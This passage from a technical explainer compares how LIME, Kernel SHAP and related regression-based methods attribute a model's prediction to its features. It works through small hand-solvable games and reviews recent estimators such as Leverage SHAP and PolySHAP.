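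The choice between the two versions depends on whether an explanation should distinguish two models that agree on every input that can occur. Background averages distinguish f = x1 from f = x2, which matters to someone debugging the program or planning to change one of its inputs. Conditional expectations give both models the same scores, which suits someone who wants to know what each feature reveals about the prediction. Sarpong and Commey similarly divide the two versions between debugging and predictive importance. On that reading, both versions can be right about the copied feature, because the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 and the scores of 1 and 0 measure different things.

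### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one version. *shapr* (2025), which presents an R and Python package for conditional Shapley values, warns that background averages are misleading when features depend strongly on each other. It attributes their continued popularity to simpler computation and the convenience of Lundberg and Lee's software. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the arguments for both sides using the model f = x1, then mainly uses conditional expectations.

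The most used software has moved the other way. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, offers both options, but recent releases default to background averages, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The paper accepts that background averages have a sound causal interpretation, but bases its own measure of a feature's overall importance on the conditional version.

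TreeSHAP's other option, which many users take to be the conditional one, only roughly approximates it. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the software follows both branches and weights them by how much of the training data went each way. As Kumar and colleagues note, a tree contains no information about features it doesn't use. If a tree splits only on x1, TreeSHAP would therefore give the copy x2 a score of zero, although the true conditional score is 1/2.

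A third proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps the conditional expectation but doesn't weight all orders equally. It counts only some of them, such as those in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) argues that these values are an honest measure of importance for data with very many features, such as genes. If x1 causes x2 in the copied-feature example, only the order that starts with x1 counts, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. If x2 causes x1, the scores are reversed, although the model uses only x1. The user must supply causal knowledge as well as a value function, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

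Sarpong and Commey recommend, more modestly, that any paper reporting Shapley values name the value function it used. Naming the software is not enough for TreeSHAP, because its two settings can give different scores for the same model and input.

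## Which properties do LIME's scores break, and why?

LIME and SHAP can give different scores even when they share a mapping function, because they summarize the outputs for the coalitions differently. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's default settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both, but they do not work out which. Two games small enough to solve by hand show that the two failures have different causes and can occur separately.

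Both failures occur only when features interact. If the outputs for the coalitions are additive, LIME's regression fits them exactly whatever the weights, and its scores equal the Shapley values.

### How LIME computes its scores

Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as a search for a simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z') [f(h_x(z')) − g(z')]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over a sample of altered inputs. The weighting kernel π gives each one a weight, and Ω charges g for being complicated. In practice the procedure has six steps:

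1. Split the input into M parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Draw random coalitions of these parts, by first picking how many parts to keep and then picking which ones.
3. Turn each coalition into an altered input and record the model's output for it.
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to x.
5. Choose K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero.
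6. Fit a linear model to the chosen features by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the scores, and every other feature scores zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

The software differs from this description. According to LIME's documentation, the final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. The software also fits an offset and returns it with the scores.

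### The default weighting kernel

For text and images, the software measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The original input is a vector of M ones. The cosine between this vector and the vector for a coalition S is |S| / (√M × √|S|), or √(|S|/M), so the distance is D = 1 − √(|S|/M).

The software then turns distances into weights. DIANNA, a Python toolkit that reuses LIME's code, shows how. The kernel in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* is the square root of exp(−distance²/width²), with the cosine distance multiplied by 100. The default width for text in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* is 25. Substituting these values gives

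π(S) = exp(−(100D)² / (2 × 25²)) = exp(−8 (1 − √(|S|/M))²)

For images, LIME's default width is 0.25 and the distance has no factor of 100, which gives the same formula.

| Features missing | Weight with M = 2 | Weight with M = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Two | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| Three | | 0.0003 |

For tables, the software uses a width of 0.75√M and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the number of missing features. The weight becomes exp(−(8/9)(1 − |S|/M)), which never falls below 0.41, so this kernel is much flatter. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note that LIME's defaults for tables, images and text are all close to limiting cases in which LIME becomes another method.

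### The sickness score

The sickness score is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. If LIME is fitted to each of these four cases once, using its text and image kernel and no penalty, it gives fever and cough −2.99 each, with an offset of 7.99. SHAP gives them 1 each, with an offset of 0.

The difference arises because the empty coalition has a weight of only 0.0003, so it barely affects the regression. With three numbers to fit, the regression can match the other three outputs (5, 5 and 2) exactly, using an offset of 8 and scores of −3 and −3. The explanation model then predicts a sickness score of about 8 for a patient with no symptoms, while the original model outputs 0.

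These scores violate local accuracy because the offset is not the output for the empty coalition, although the total, 2.003, is almost right. LIME's measure of fit would not reveal the problem. The software reports R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for, and here it is 0.995 because the one output that the fit gets badly wrong has very little weight.

LIME's scores do not violate consistency. With two features, each score is a weighted average of the feature's two marginal contributions, which for fever are 5 and −3. The text and image kernel gives the 5 a weight of about 0.1 per cent and the −3 a weight of 99.9 per cent. These weights depend on the kernel, not the model, so a feature's score cannot fall when its marginal contributions rise. The Shapley value weights the two contributions equally.

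Small changes to the method can reverse the sign of the scores:

| Regression over all four coalitions | Each symptom | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image kernel | −2.99 | 7.99 | 2.00 |
| Same kernel, no offset | 1.80 | 0 | 3.61 |
| Table kernel | 0.13 | 2.97 | 3.22 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 2 |

(The totals here and below come from unrounded scores.)

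Without an offset, as in the formula in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper, each symptom scores 1.80. With the table kernel, each scores slightly above zero. A user could therefore get opposite explanations of the same output depending on whether the two symptoms were stored as words in a note or as columns in a table. In their 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee found a similar sensitivity in larger models. Besides the reversed effects in their ten-feature tree, they found that LIME's kernel changed the size of the effects in a tree that used only three of 100 features.

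### Three men and one prize

LIME's scores do break consistency in the SHAP paper's other game. Three men, Adam, Ben and Carl, answer quiz questions, and together they receive one dollar for each question that the best of them got right. Adam got 5 right, Ben 4 and Carl 0, so they receive $5. A coalition earns the best score among its members, and an empty coalition earns nothing.

Adam adds 5 when Ben is absent and 1 when Ben is present. Ben adds 4 when Adam is absent and 0 when he is present. Carl never adds anything. Adam comes before Ben in half of all orders, so averaging over the orders gives Shapley values of 3 for Adam, 2 for Ben and 0 for Carl.

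| Regression over all eight coalitions | Adam | Ben | Carl | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image kernel | 1.92 | 0.92 | −0.03 | 2.51 | 5.32 |
| Table kernel | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.32 | 5.73 |
| Equal weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Text and image kernel, both ends fixed | 2.65 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

To see where LIME's numbers come from, write the prize as 5a + 4b − 4ab, where a and b are 1 if Adam and Ben play and 0 otherwise. The terms 5a and 4b fit the additive form and pass straight into the scores. The interaction term −4ab does not fit, so the regression replaces ab with the closest additive formula it can find. Under the text and image kernel, that formula is

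−0.63 + 0.77a + 0.77b + 0.008c

where c is 1 if Carl plays. Multiplying it by −4 and adding 5a + 4b gives the first row of the table. Adam's 1.92 is thus 23 per cent of his contribution without Ben plus 77 per cent of his contribution with Ben.

Both parts of local accuracy fail here. The offset is 2.51 when the output for the empty coalition is 0, and the total is 5.32 when the output is 5. An ordinary regression can miss any single point if that reduces the error elsewhere, including the original input, which has the highest weight but is only one of the eight points.

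### Why Carl gets less than nothing

Consistency applies in both directions, so a feature with the same marginal contributions in two models must get the same score in both. Carl's marginal contributions are zero in the quiz, as they would be in a game where nobody ever earns anything. LIME gives everyone zero in that game because there is nothing to fit. To be consistent, it would also have to give Carl zero in the quiz, but it gives him −0.03.

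The violation also occurs without exact ties. Suppose the prize grows by one cent whenever Carl plays. That change is additive, so it raises his score by exactly 0.01, to about −0.02. Carl now increases the prize in every coalition he joins, but LIME still gives him a negative score.

The 0.008c in the formula above is responsible. After weighting, whether Carl plays carries a little information about whether Adam and Ben both play, so the regression fits ab better with a c term. This is because the text and image kernel rises unevenly with the size of the coalition. Adding a man multiplies the weight by about 714 when nobody is playing, by 3.2 when one man is and by 1.3 when two are.

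If adding a man always multiplied the group's weight by the same factor, the men's appearances in the weighted data would be independent of one another, so Carl's score would be exactly zero. Equal weights have this property, with a factor of 1. The table kernel also has it, with a factor of 1.34 for three features, which is consistent with the proof that LIME for tables ignores features that the model does not use.

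### Each failure without the other

Equal weights break local accuracy but not consistency. They give Adam, Ben and Carl their Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0, but with an offset of 1, the total is 6. In general, equal weights give each feature its Banzhaf value, the plain average of its marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features. An average of marginal contributions with fixed weights cannot break consistency.

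An apparently sensible repair produces the opposite case. Suppose we force the regression to match the output for nobody (0) and for all three men (5), and keep the text and image kernel's weights on the other six coalitions. Local accuracy then holds by construction. But the scores become 2.65, 1.65 and 0.70, so Carl receives 70 cents of a prize he contributed nothing to. The repair corrects the total by spreading the shortfall equally over the three men, which makes the consistency failure much larger.

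The same repair also works for the sickness score. The two symptoms are interchangeable and their scores must sum to 2, so each gets 1 under any kernel that depends only on coalition size. Showing why the choice of kernel matters once the ends are fixed therefore requires a game with more than two features.

### What survives any kernel

Some properties hold however one chooses the weights. Lin and colleagues write LIME's scores, without a penalty, as a fixed table of coefficients multiplied by the outputs for all the coalitions. The coefficients depend on the kernel and on whether the regression has an offset, but not on the model. This has several consequences:

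- **Sums.** The scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. A penalty of the Lasso kind breaks this.
- **Constants.** Adding 10 to every output raises the offset by 10 and leaves the scores alone.
- **Symmetry.** Two features with identical marginal contributions get identical scores, provided that the kernel depends only on the coalition's size. Swapping the two scores would leave the error unchanged, and the regression has a single best solution, so the scores must already be equal. Ridge and Lasso penalties preserve this as long as the solution is unique, because they treat all features alike.

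The rule about constants is a weaker version of consistency. If every feature has the same marginal contributions in two models, the models' outputs differ only by a constant, so LIME gives them the same scores. Consistency also applies to a single feature when the other features' contributions differ. Carl's contributions are the same in the quiz and in the game without prizes, but Adam's and Ben's are not, so LIME violates consistency by giving Carl different scores, without breaking the rule about constants.

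Two other properties depend on the kernel. A feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero only under some kernels. Local accuracy holds for every model only if the empty and full coalitions both have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model's output on both.

Missingness holds automatically for text, because a word absent from the text is not one of the M parts and gets no score. Apart from sampling noise, LIME also has the implementation invariance that DeepLIFT and LRP lack, because it uses only the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues point out that every method that removes features has this property.

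### What the penalty and the sampling add

The calculations above leave out two parts of LIME, and both can move the scores further.

A ridge penalty pulls the scores towards zero, but its effect weakens as the number of samples grows, because each sample adds to the error term and not to the penalty. With a penalty equal to the sum of the squared scores, each symptom's score shrinks from −2.99 to −0.60 if LIME samples each of the four coalitions of the sickness score once. If it samples each one 250 times, which matches the default of 1,000 samples for images, the score is −2.95. The penalty therefore matters little when there are many samples and few features.

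The limit on the number of features can do more damage, because it breaks symmetry. If a user asks for a single feature, LIME must keep either fever or cough, although nothing distinguishes them. Under the text and image kernel, the feature it keeps gets a score of −1.99, the other gets zero, and the total is 3.00 instead of 2.

The way LIME samples coalitions affects the scores even when the sample is unlimited. A coalition's influence on the fit is its weight multiplied by how often the sampler draws it, so the sampler acts as a second kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure picks a coalition size first, which makes every size equally common. With three men, it draws the full coalition three times as often as any particular pair. With these frequencies and the text and image kernel, Adam scores 1.78, Ben 0.78 and Carl −0.17. Carl contributes nothing, but his score is now more than five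 times as far below zero as before.

In LIME for tables, a numerical feature is present in only about a quarter of the samples. If the four outputs of the sickness score stayed the same, each symptom would score 2.26 instead of 0.13. Under the table kernel, the score is 5 − 8p, where p is the weighted share of samples in which the other symptom is present, so the score is negative when p is above 5/8.

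A finite sample also adds random error. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that for linear models this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

### Local accuracy fails even for linear models

In the same paper, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the scores to which LIME for tables converges when the model is linear. They set the penalty to zero and measure the distance between the inputs themselves, whereas the default software compares the vectors of ones and zeros. Their formula for a feature's score amounts to

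slope × (average value inside the input's bin − average value outside it)

where both averages use the kernel's weights. The scores are therefore proportional to the model's slopes, which Garreau and von Luxburg count as good news for LIME, because it finds features that matter.

Their formula also gives a score of zero whenever the two averages are equal, however steep the slope. Suppose that a model has one feature and returns its value, that the feature follows a standard normal distribution, and that the input is 0.5, in a bin from 0 to 0.67. With a kernel width of about 0.69, the weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so the model's only feature scores zero. A wider kernel gives it a positive score. A narrower one gives it a negative score, because most of the remaining weight outside the bin then lies just above 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg call the width hard to tune,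 and the teaching text *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* lists the kernel's width and type as settings that someone has to choose.

The offset and the scores do not add up to the model's output here either. They add up to its output at the weighted average point of the input's bin, because the regression uses only the input's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this difference does not generally vanish. Since the original model has no interactions, the difference comes from step 1 of the procedure, which replaces a number with a bin, rather than from the additive model.

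Text avoids this problem because removing a word is a cleaner operation than leaving a bin. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting scores for LIME's default text software without feature selection. For a linear model, a word's score is approximately the model's coefficient for that word times the word's TF-IDF value (its count, scaled up if the word is rare). For simple decision trees, LIME gives large scores to the words that determine the prediction.

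### Is −3 a mistake?

Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity rather than dividing an output among features. An explanation has local fidelity if it matches the model's behaviour near the input being explained. By that standard, −3 is a good answer for the sickness score. The patient's nearest neighbours have only a fever or only a cough, and removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5.

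Comparing the two explanation models on all four coalitions makes the trade-off visible:

| Symptoms present | Model | LIME's g | SHAP's g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Fever only | 5 | 4.99 | 1 |
| Cough only | 5 | 4.99 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 7.99 | 0 |

LIME is almost exactly right in three of the four cases and off by 8 in the other, while SHAP is exactly right in two and off by 4 in the other two. LIME's −3 is the better guide to what curing the fever would do to the score, since SHAP's +1 might suggest that the score would fall. But LIME doesn't explain how the score got from 0 to 2, because its two values, both −3, don't add up to an increase.

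Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that a linear model may not be faithful if f is strongly non-linear even near x, and they suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user. The software returns the explanation model's prediction for the original input, so a user can at least compare 5.32 with the true prize of 5.

This defence works better for local accuracy than for consistency. Carl never changes the prize in a neighbourhood of any size, so his −0.03 does not describe the model's local behaviour. The other two scores are not purely local either. Removing Adam lowers the prize by 1 and removing Ben leaves it unchanged, but LIME gives them 1.92 and 0.92 because it also counts coalitions further away.

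LIME's scores become less local as the number of features grows. The text and image kernel depends on the share of features present, so an image with half of its patches missing has a weight of 0.50 whether it has two patches or 100. If the sampler flips a fair coin for each of 100 patches, almost every altered image keeps between 35 and 65 of them and has a weight between 0.26 and 0.74. The sample includes the original image but practically no images missing just a few patches. The scores then describe how the model responds when about half of the picture is grey, which may differ a great deal from how it responds to the loss of one patch.

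## How does a change of kernel turn LIME into a Shapley estimator?

LIME's regression and the Shapley formula both turn the outputs for the coalitions into one score per feature. Theorem 2 of the SHAP paper describes the settings under which they give the same scores. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It needs squared error, no penalty, and a weighting kernel that gives each coalition of k features out of M the weight

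π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. LIME already uses squared error, so the theorem asks it to drop the penalty and change the kernel. This weight is the Shapley kernel. With four features it is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two. With three features it is 1/3 for all six coalitions in between the empty and the full one.

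### Why these weights work

The denominator is zero when k = 0 and when k = M, so the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. Any error on them would make the total error infinite, so the explanation model must match both outputs exactly. Matching the output for the empty coalition fixes the offset, and matching the output for the full coalition fixes the sum of the scores. Software can avoid the infinite weights by substituting these two conditions into the regression. For the sickness score, the offset is 0 and cough's score is 2 minus fever's score f. The regression then minimizes (5 − f)² + (5 − (2 − f))², which gives f = 1.

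The finite weights settle how the scores divide the total, and a short argument shows why they have this form:

1. Raise feature i's score a little and lower feature j's by the same amount. The total does not change, and neither does the prediction for any coalition that contains both features or neither. Only coalitions with exactly one of the two matter.
2. At the best fit, no such trade reduces the error. This makes φi − φj a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all coalitions T of the other features, using the kernel's weight for a coalition of size |T| + 1.
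3. The Shapley kernel simplifies to 1 / [M × C(M − 2, k − 1)], and C(M − 2, k − 1) is the number of coalitions of size k that contain i but not j. Every size therefore has the same total weight in the average.
4. By the Shapley formula, the difference between two Shapley values is an average of the same quantities, and every size counts equally there too.
5. The regression thus gets all the differences between scores right, and the infinite weights get the total right. Only one list of scores has both.

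In the quiz, where Adam got 5 questions right, Ben 4 and Carl 0, replacing Carl with Adam raises the prize by 5 if nobody else plays and by 1 if Ben does, an average of 3. Replacing Ben with Adam raises it by 1 whether or not Carl plays. The only scores with these differences that add up to 5 are 3 for Adam, 2 for Ben and 0 for Carl. LIME's text and image kernel instead gives the 5 a weight of about 0.24 and the 1 a weight of about 0.76, which shrinks Adam's lead over Carl from 3 to 1.95. This is why Carl received 70 cents when the regression fixed both ends but kept LIME's kernel.

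The average in step 2 must be correct for every possible game, so this kernel is the only one based on coalition size that works, up to a constant factor. Lundberg and Lee give the looser intuition that the Shapley formula is a difference of means and a mean minimizes squared error, so it is reasonable to look for a weighted regression that reproduces the formula.

Without a penalty, the scores are also linear in the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues list the coefficients for the Shapley kernel. The output for a coalition of size k is multiplied by (k − 1)!(M − k)!/M! in the score of each member and by −k!(M − k − 1)!/M! in the score of each non-member. Fever's score is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 − ½ × 0 = 1. Every output enters every feature's score, which is the method's practical advantage.

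### A result from 1988

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau had already written the Shapley value as the solution of a least-squares problem in 1988. Lundberg and Lee cite them in a footnote, saying they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper. Later papers on estimating Shapley values usually credit both. Lundberg and Lee's own contribution was to notice that LIME solves a problem of the same form, so LIME and Shapley estimation can be compared by their kernels.

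Changing the kernel is not always enough to turn LIME's software into Kernel SHAP. The software must also drop its limit on the number of features and account for how it samples coalitions, since the sampling acts as a second kernel. Lundberg and Lee write that LIME's mapping function is equivalent to setting missing features to their means. This fairly describes grey image patches but not LIME for tables, which replaces missing features with values from other bins. With the Shapley kernel, LIME for tables would return the Shapley values of the unusual game defined by those replacements.

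### Other kernels, other scores

The same regression returns other familiar scores when the weights change. In the quiz, four kernels give:

| Coalitions with weight | Adam | Ben | Carl | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by the Shapley kernel | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All, equally | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Full, and those missing one man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Empty, and those with one man | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

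Weighting all coalitions equally gives the Banzhaf values, because each feature is present in half of the coalitions regardless of which other features are present. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree in the quiz because it has only pairwise interactions, but they can differ when three or more features interact.

In the last two rows, the regression has exactly as many parameters as outputs to fit, so the fit is perfect. If the weight is on the full coalition and those missing one feature, each score is the drop in output from removing that feature. This is the leave-one-out method, or occlusion. If the weight is on the empty coalition and the single features, each score is the change in output from adding that feature alone.

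Researchers accept the Banzhaf result but disagree about who proved it. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a 1992 paper by Hammer and Holzman. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) write in *Kernel Banzhaf* that Hammer and Holzman covered only games whose outputs are 0 or 1 and never fall as a coalition grows. Liu and colleagues prove a version for all games, in which the regression codes a present feature as +½ and a missing one as −½.

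### Where LIME's defaults fall

Lin and colleagues place LIME within this family. They write its kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance 1 − √(k/M). As σ² grows, the weights become equal and LIME approaches the Banzhaf value. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the weight concentrates on nearly full coalitions and LIME approaches leave-one-out. They give LIME's defaults as σ² = 0.25 for images, 25 for text and 0.75√M for tables. From a numerical comparison with 10 to 25 features, they conclude that all three are close to the Banzhaf value.

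Those defaults do not match the code. LIME's text kernel is exp(−8D²), as DIANNA's code shows, and its image kernel is the same, so σ² is 0.125 for both. That is 1/200 of the value Lin and colleagues state for text. LIME for tables uses a different distance. The error matters when there are few features. With σ² = 25, each symptom in the sickness score would get 0.96, close to its Banzhaf value of 1. With the software's default, it gets −2.99, close to its leave-one-out score of −3.

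With more features, Lin and colleagues' conclusion holds up better than their evidence for it. They measure the distance between two methods by comparing the full tables of coefficients that turn outputs into scores. For 25 features, the Banzhaf value's coefficients are so small that a method scoring every feature zero would be within 0.002 of it, so a small distance shows little. The average size of the coalitions that each kernel weights is more informative. With ten features, it is 5 for the equal weights that give the Banzhaf value, 5.7 for LIME's text and image kernel, and 9.1 for leave-one-out. LIME's default is thus near the Banzhaf value with ten features, but the same formula is near leave-one-out with two.

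### Does the family unify its members?

The regression family is a more informative grouping than Definition 1. If the weights depend only on coalition size and there is no penalty, every member satisfies symmetry and implementation invariance, among other properties. These properties rule out random scores and, in general, DeepLIFT and LRP.

But the family does not determine a unique attribution. For the sickness score, each symptom's attribution can be anything from −3 (leave-one-out) to 5 (each symptom on its own), depending on the kernel.

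The regression also gives no separate reason to prefer Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee contrast their kernel with LIME's, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose heuristically, but they found their own by working backwards from Shapley values. One can do the same for the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out. The case for the Shapley kernel therefore rests on local accuracy, consistency and symmetry, the same properties used to argue for Shapley values without the regression.

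The Shapley kernel would not be the natural choice if the only goal were the closest fit to the model. For the sickness score, whose true outputs are 0, 5, 5 and 2, the squared errors add up to 32 for SHAP's explanation model and about 64 for LIME's. Equal weights give outputs of 2, 3, 3 and 4 and a lower total of 16. Under LIME's own weights, LIME fits better than SHAP, with an error of 0.02 compared with about 16.

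### What happens to "local"

The Shapley kernel abandons LIME's idea that altered inputs count for more the closer they are to the original. Lundberg and Lee plot it for 15 features and point out that it is symmetric, unlike earlier kernels:

| Features present, of 15 | LIME's text and image kernel | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.00004 |
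| 14 | 0.99 | 0.067 |
| 15 | 1 | infinite |

The Shapley kernel gives a picture with 14 of its 15 patches painted grey the same weight as a picture with one grey patch. It gives infinite weight to the completely grey picture, which is the furthest from the original that the mapping function can produce. A coalition of seven patches has 1/1,716 of the weight of a single patch, but there are so many coalitions of seven that together they have a quarter of the total weight of the single patches.

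SHAP remains local in a weaker sense, because it explains one prediction and the features that are present keep their values from that input. But its scores describe the whole path from a blank input to the original, not how the model behaves near the original. Someone who wants to know what a small change to the input would do has no reason to use the Shapley kernel.

### Estimating all the scores at once

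Both the exact regression and the Shapley formula require the outputs for all 2^M coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The regression has a practical advantage when there is only time to evaluate a sample of coalitions, because it uses each output to estimate every feature's score. Methods that sample marginal contributions typically use each pair of outputs for only one feature's score.

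Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and then weights them equally, because weighting them by the kernel again would count it twice.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling values and LIME's software on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of its 100. For a single input to each tree, they estimated one feature's score with each method, using more and more model evaluations. They repeated every estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling values for the same accuracy. LIME's estimates, as in the 2016 tests, could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

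The test is small, with one feature per tree, and its version of Kernel SHAP departs from Theorem 2. The theorem requires the penalty to be zero, but the test uses a debiased Lasso, a penalized regression corrected for the shrinkage the penalty causes. Lundberg and Lee report that the gain in accuracy is largest with such a penalty. A penalty that pushes weak scores to zero suits a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features, so the second tree's results in particular are weak evidence about models that use most of their inputs.

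### Pairs of coalitions

Before *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021), nobody had shown whether Kernel SHAP's estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, because its solution combines two sampled quantities in a way that is hard to analyze. One of them records how often each pair of features occurs together in the sample. Covert and Lee noticed that the expected value of this quantity can be calculated exactly from the kernel, and using it in place of the sampled value gave them a provably unbiased version.

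The unbiased version was much worse. In 250 runs on a prediction from census data, nearly all of the error in both versions was random variation, and the original had far less of it and almost no bias. The reason is easiest to see when the features do not interact. Kernel SHAP then recovers the scores exactly once its sample contains enough different coalitions, as Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values*. The unbiased version still has sampling noise, because its exact quantity does not match the coalitions it drew.

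Covert and Lee's more useful change was to sample each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. They compared the number of samples needed to reach the same error on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. Without this pairing, Kernel SHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples, or about 9 times on average. The unpaired version of the unbiased estimator needed between 90 and 17,437 times as many. They also added a rule that stops sampling when the largest standard deviation among the scores falls below a chosen share, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest score.

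In the quiz, Adam alone wins 5, and Ben and Carl without him win 4 of the possible 5. This pair of coalitions shows that Adam adds 5 when he comes first and 1 when he comes last, and the average is his Shapley value of 3. If the regression is fitted to the empty and full coalitions, Adam alone, Ben alone and the complements of those two, it returns exactly 3, 2 and 0 for Adam, Ben and Carl. If it is fitted to the empty and full coalitions, each man alone, and Adam and Ben together, it uses the same number of evaluations but only one complete pair, and it returns 3.4, 2.4 and −0.8.

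### Which coalitions to sample

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are also a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced them with leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. Computing these scores normally means going through all 2^M coalitions, but they proved that the leverage score of a coalition of size k is 1 / C(M, k). Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to M − 1 uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size.

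Musco and Witter prove that a regression fits almost as well as one on all coalitions if the number of model evaluations is roughly proportional to M log M. How close the scores come to the Shapley values also depends on how far the game is from additive, and in their experiments all the regression methods lost accuracy as the game became less additive. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee when they submitted the paper, but other researchers have since proved one.

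Their experiments used eight datasets and tree models, for which exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. The table gives the median error over 100 runs on four of the datasets, with ten evaluations per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley values, divided by the squared norm of the true values.

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP, basic | Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
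|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

The SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP samples coalitions in pairs and avoids drawing the same one twice. Leverage SHAP also does both, and on average its error is half the library's. In a separate comparison, Musco and Witter found that pairing alone cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more, so most of the progress since 2017 comes from pairing rather than the choice of sampling probabilities.

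Researchers are still debating which sampling probabilities are best. With 15 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature four times as often as coalitions of seven, while Leverage SHAP draws both sizes equally often. *Adalina* (2026) derives an intermediate distribution for its own family of estimators, which would draw coalitions of one feature twice as often as coalitions of seven. It also cites a game constructed to show that an unbiased variant of Kernel SHAP can be worse than one with leverage sampling by a factor of √M.

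The approach carries over to other regressions in the family. Liu and colleagues' method, Kernel Banzhaf, samples the equal-weight regression in pairs to estimate Banzhaf values. They tested it on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 evaluations per feature. Its median error was 13 to 29 times lower than that of ordinary Monte Carlo sampling on seven of the datasets, and its median error on the eighth rounded to zero.

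### Estimators that are no longer additive

The most accurate recent estimators of Shapley values fit non-additive models. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits a polynomial that includes interactions between features, then divides each interaction equally among the features involved. For the sickness score, the polynomial is 5z'1 + 5z'2 − 8z'1z'2, and each symptom's score is 5 − 8/2 = 1. A polynomial fits the sampled outputs more closely than an additive model does, so the scores derived from it vary less from one sample to the next.

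This work also explained why pairing helps so much. Mayer and Wüthrich had proved that Kernel SHAP with pairs is exact for games that, like the quiz, have no interactions among three or more features. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that for any game the method returns the same scores as fitting a polynomial with all pairwise interactions, provided the sample is large enough to fit that polynomial. Kernel SHAP with pairs therefore gets the benefit of the pairwise terms without estimating them, and with 100 features there are 4,950 of these terms.

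A richer polynomial therefore has to include interactions among three features to improve on paired Kernel SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions in each with up to 20,000 evaluations. The version with all three-way interactions was the most accurate on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features the improvement was modest, because there are too many three-way interactions to include (161,700 for 100 features).

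Only one other estimator, RegressionMSR from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), came close. It can fit a model made of decision trees to the sampled outputs, compute that model's Shapley values, and then use the same sample to correct for the trees' errors. It did badly on one of the two synthetic games. Its good results on tabular data may also overstate how well it works, since the models being explained there were also made of decision trees.

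## Is DeepLIFT an approximation of Shapley values?

Kernel SHAP's estimates get closer to the Shapley values as it takes more samples. DeepLIFT has no sample count to increase, and its single backward pass always returns the same attributions. How close those attributions are to the Shapley values depends on the network and on the rule DeepLIFT applies at each neuron.

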